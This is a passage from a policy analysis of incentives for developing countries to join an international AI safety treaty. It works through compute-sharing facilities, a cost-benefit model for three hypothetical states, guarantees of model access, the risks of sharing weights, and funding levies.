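The two civil society networks that called for a moratorium on high-risk AI also want a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) describes it as a public computing facility with a central hub and a network of research centres, open to researchers and innovators from developing countries. Developing countries need this access because, according to an estimate cited by the World Internet Conference, chips such as GPUs often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost rich ones, relative to income per head.

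Even a fairly small shared facility could give many countries useful computing power. A thousand chips running all year provide 8.76 million chip-hours, which would cost about $17.5 million at $2 an hour. If 50 countries split those hours equally, each would get about 175,000, enough for a training run of roughly 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A run of that size would be useful for building a model in local languages, and it would be far below the European threshold.

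Neither the networks' proposal nor the Group of 77's request for voluntary funding makes help depend on accepting safety duties. This makes sense if the purpose is development, but money a country receives whether or not it joins doesn't count towards T, so it gives the country no extra reason to join. It could still help indirectly by paying for officials and evaluators who would make compliance cheaper.

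To make help an incentive to join, governments would have to reserve part of it for members, which many developing countries would call coercion. A reasonable compromise would leave general training and research grants open to everyone but pay for inspectors, registers and secure computing centres only in countries that join. The treaty creates those costs, so limiting that money to members is easier to justify.

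### The decision for three invented states

The participation condition, R + T + E > C + F, shows how these terms might work together. A state joins if the harm averted by its own membership (R), what it receives (T) and what it would lose if excluded (E) outweigh its compliance costs (C) and the policy choices it gives up (F).

Three versions of a hypothetical treaty all require members to register large data centres, admit inspectors and train no model above a compute cap. The first is a flat rule, which gives every member the same duties and no help. The second adds transfers, and the third replaces the transfers with a ban on chips and frontier models for non-members. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

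| State | Flat rule | With transfers | With exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0 against 3: stays out | 4 against 3: joins | 10 against 3: joins |
| Data-centre host | 5 against 34: stays out | 11 against 34: stays out | 205 against 34: joins |
| Aspiring builder | 20 against 510: stays out | 70 against 510: stays out | 320 against 110: joins |

The user state has no large data centre, so R is zero. Compliance costs it $2 million and it gives up policy choices worth $1 million, so any transfer worth more than $3 million is enough. The table uses $4 million. Reducing the state's duties would lower the transfer needed. If it only had to run a contact office costing $150,000 a year, a transfer worth $1.2 million would be enough.

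The user state would join to avoid exclusion, because it would lose 10 without foreign models. But if it could run good open-weight models instead, the loss might be only 2, and it would stay out. Its decision therefore depends on whether developers outside the agreement keep publishing strong models.

The host would lose $100 billion in a catastrophe, and its membership lowers the yearly probability of one by 0.005 percentage points, so its expected benefit (R) is $5 million a year. Compliance costs $4 million. The largest figure is F, the $30 million value of being free to attract developers with lighter rules than its neighbours. A transfer of $6 million is far too small to make up for losing that freedom.

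Suppose that rival hosts join at the same time. Developers would have few other places to go, so F might fall to 3. R might rise to 8, because the host would otherwise be one of the last havens. The host would then join even under the flat rule, by 8 to 7. This result is fragile, because halving R to 4 would reverse it and nobody can measure such tiny changes in probability. Negotiators would be wiser to rely on the fall in F, which they could secure with a clause that brings the duties into force only once an agreed group of hosts has ratified the treaty.

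The builder's decision depends mostly on F, the value it places on the freedom to train large models, which is $500 million a year. Its compliance cost is $10 million a year, and R is $20 million. It would need more than $490 million a year to accept the cap without any threat.

Exclusion would cut the builder off from chips and foreign models, costing the rest of its economy 300 (E). It would also reduce the value of its freedom to train (F) from 500 to 100, because that freedom is worth much less to a country that can't buy chips. But if China offered to supply the builder, E might fall to 50 and F would return to 500. The builder would then weigh 70 in favor of joining against 510 in favor of staying out, and it would stay out.

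Changing the rule would be cheaper than paying the builder to accept it. If the treaty required safety tests instead of imposing a cap, F might fall to 20. With a transfer of 50, the comparison would be 70 against 30, and the builder would join. Without the transfer, it would be 20 against 30, and the builder would still narrowly stay out. However, the builder could train a more dangerous model as long as it tested it, which advocates of a halt would not accept.

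Exclusion brings in all three states in the table, but the table's figures are based on the assumption that members control the supply of chips and models. A coalition without the United States would control neither. For now, the governments most interested in binding rules can mainly offer transfers and lighter duties, which work well for persuading states that use AI to join but badly for persuading those that build it.

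### Whether governments can promise access to models

American companies own most of the frontier models that a treaty might offer to smaller states. A government can promise not to block exports, but it needs a contract or a law to back a promise that a company will keep a model available at an affordable price. The order that cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how easily a government can take access away, but it isn't evidence that any government can guarantee access.

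Governments could make the promise of access more credible by buying several years of it in advance and passing it on to members. They could also require developers, as a condition of operating at home, to serve customers in every member state on equal terms. The treaty could also limit how long a government order can suspend access.

Access to open-weight models would be the easiest to guarantee, because neither the developer nor its government could withdraw them. At the prices used earlier, running ten copies of a trillion-parameter model would cost about $2.3 million a year. Open-weight models would probably be less capable than the best closed models, but a hospital might reasonably prefer a slightly worse model that it could rely on.

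Companies might support offering smaller states cheap access to AI, partly because it could win them customers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a suggestion that sharing benefits could appeal to leading countries that want a larger share of the world market. The offer is more likely to last if companies gain from it, but their gain also gives critics another reason to say that safety is a cover for commerce.

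Access to AI is also worth less than its price if the recipient can't use it. The South Centre says that providing AI without building the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion". A ministry that receives $1 million in credits from a company gets almost no value from them if it has nobody who can connect the model to its records.

### Whether sharing undermines safety

Sharing a model's weights is much riskier than providing access to the model over the internet. A developer that provides online access can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do neither once someone else has the weights. The risk of sharing computing power lies in between, because the operator controls the machines but may not know what its users are training.

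The thousand-chip facility described above, for example, could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, so a group that took control of all its capacity for a year could pass the European threshold. Each country's share would be far below that threshold but could still support a training run that required approval under the MIRI draft. The operator would need to know who its users are, check large jobs and stop countries from secretly combining their shares.

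Safety and reliable access conflict most directly over the power to switch a model off. A smaller state wants access that nobody can withdraw, while a safety authority wants to be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. No contract can fully satisfy both. As a compromise, members could share weights only for models that had passed tests and spent some time in wide use, and provide newer models over the internet. A state that lost access to the newest model would then always have an older one it could run itself.

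Inspections can also spread dangerous knowledge. Trager and colleagues note that inspectors could learn a developer's training methods, and that hackers could steal the data an international body collects. They think some useful standards need no secret knowledge, such as tests of whether a model gives instructions for terrorism. An evaluator from Kenya could help run these tests without learning how the developer trained the model. Excluding smaller states from all evaluation on security grounds would therefore be hard to justify.

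### Who would pay

If 100 user states each received $4 million a year, as in the table, the total would be $400 million, compared with about $232 million a year for the ozone fund. If lighter duties meant that each country needed only a $150,000 contact office, the total would be $15 million a year, which a few rich countries could cover without a new fund.

The World Internet Conference suggests several sources for larger sums, including funds at the World Bank and regional development banks, bonds, debt relief and private investment. Not all of these would make joining more attractive. A country that borrows $100 million at the market rate has to pay it back, so T is roughly zero. If a guarantee from rich countries lowered the interest rate by three percentage points, T would be about $3 million a year. Debt relief is a real transfer, but the framework would link it to a country's success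 in building capacity, which could leave the weakest administrations with the least.

Frontier developers could pay through a levy on private AI investment. At 0.1 per cent, it would have raised about $345 million in 2025, including $286 million from investment in the United States. The levy would be tiny for the companies and would follow the principle that those who create a risk should pay to control it. However, it would need the consent of an American government that entirely rejects global AI governance. European and Gulf governments could pay instead, though they would reasonably object to covering costs that American and Chinese companies had caused.

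### Whether pressure confirms the suspicion of pretext

Plans to exclude outsiders give some support to governments that already suspect the motives behind safety rules. The World Internet Conference's framework says some countries use export controls to seek strategic advantage "under the guise of 'technology control'". Trager and colleagues say that certification would probably be necessary for chip exports but not sufficient, so Kenya could pass the required laws, admit inspectors and still not get the chips. India and Iran made the same complaint about the Australia Group.

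The people behind the proposals have interests too. Two of the twelve people who wrote *International Governance of Civilian AI* worked for Microsoft, although the report says it doesn't necessarily represent their employers' views. Staff from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent contributed to the World Internet Conference's framework. These ties don't make the arguments wrong, but a foreign ministry would be right to check which companies each set of rules would help.

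Pressure would look less like a pretext if the treaty applied it automatically and to every country. A country that met the standards should get its chips unless an independent panel found a specific danger. A leading power that failed certification should face the same penalties as any other country, though other governments might hesitate to enforce them against the United States. Offering help for several years before restricting trade would also give willing governments time to comply and make it harder for the remaining holdouts to say they had no choice.

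Negotiators could also offer to ease existing export controls. Baker and colleagues note that the United States controls exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If inspectors could verify how buyers used the chips, the United States could replace some of the bans with supervised sales. Much of the technology for verifying this remotely is unfinished, so early agreements would depend on visits and staff interviews.

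Supervised sales would be a benefit of joining for a country that can't buy advanced chips today. A country that already buys them freely would find the supervision a new burden and would see a threat to cut off its supply as punishment. India, which wants both a secure supply and a part in writing the rules, would probably look at whether the treaty gave it a right to the chips or only permission to apply for them.
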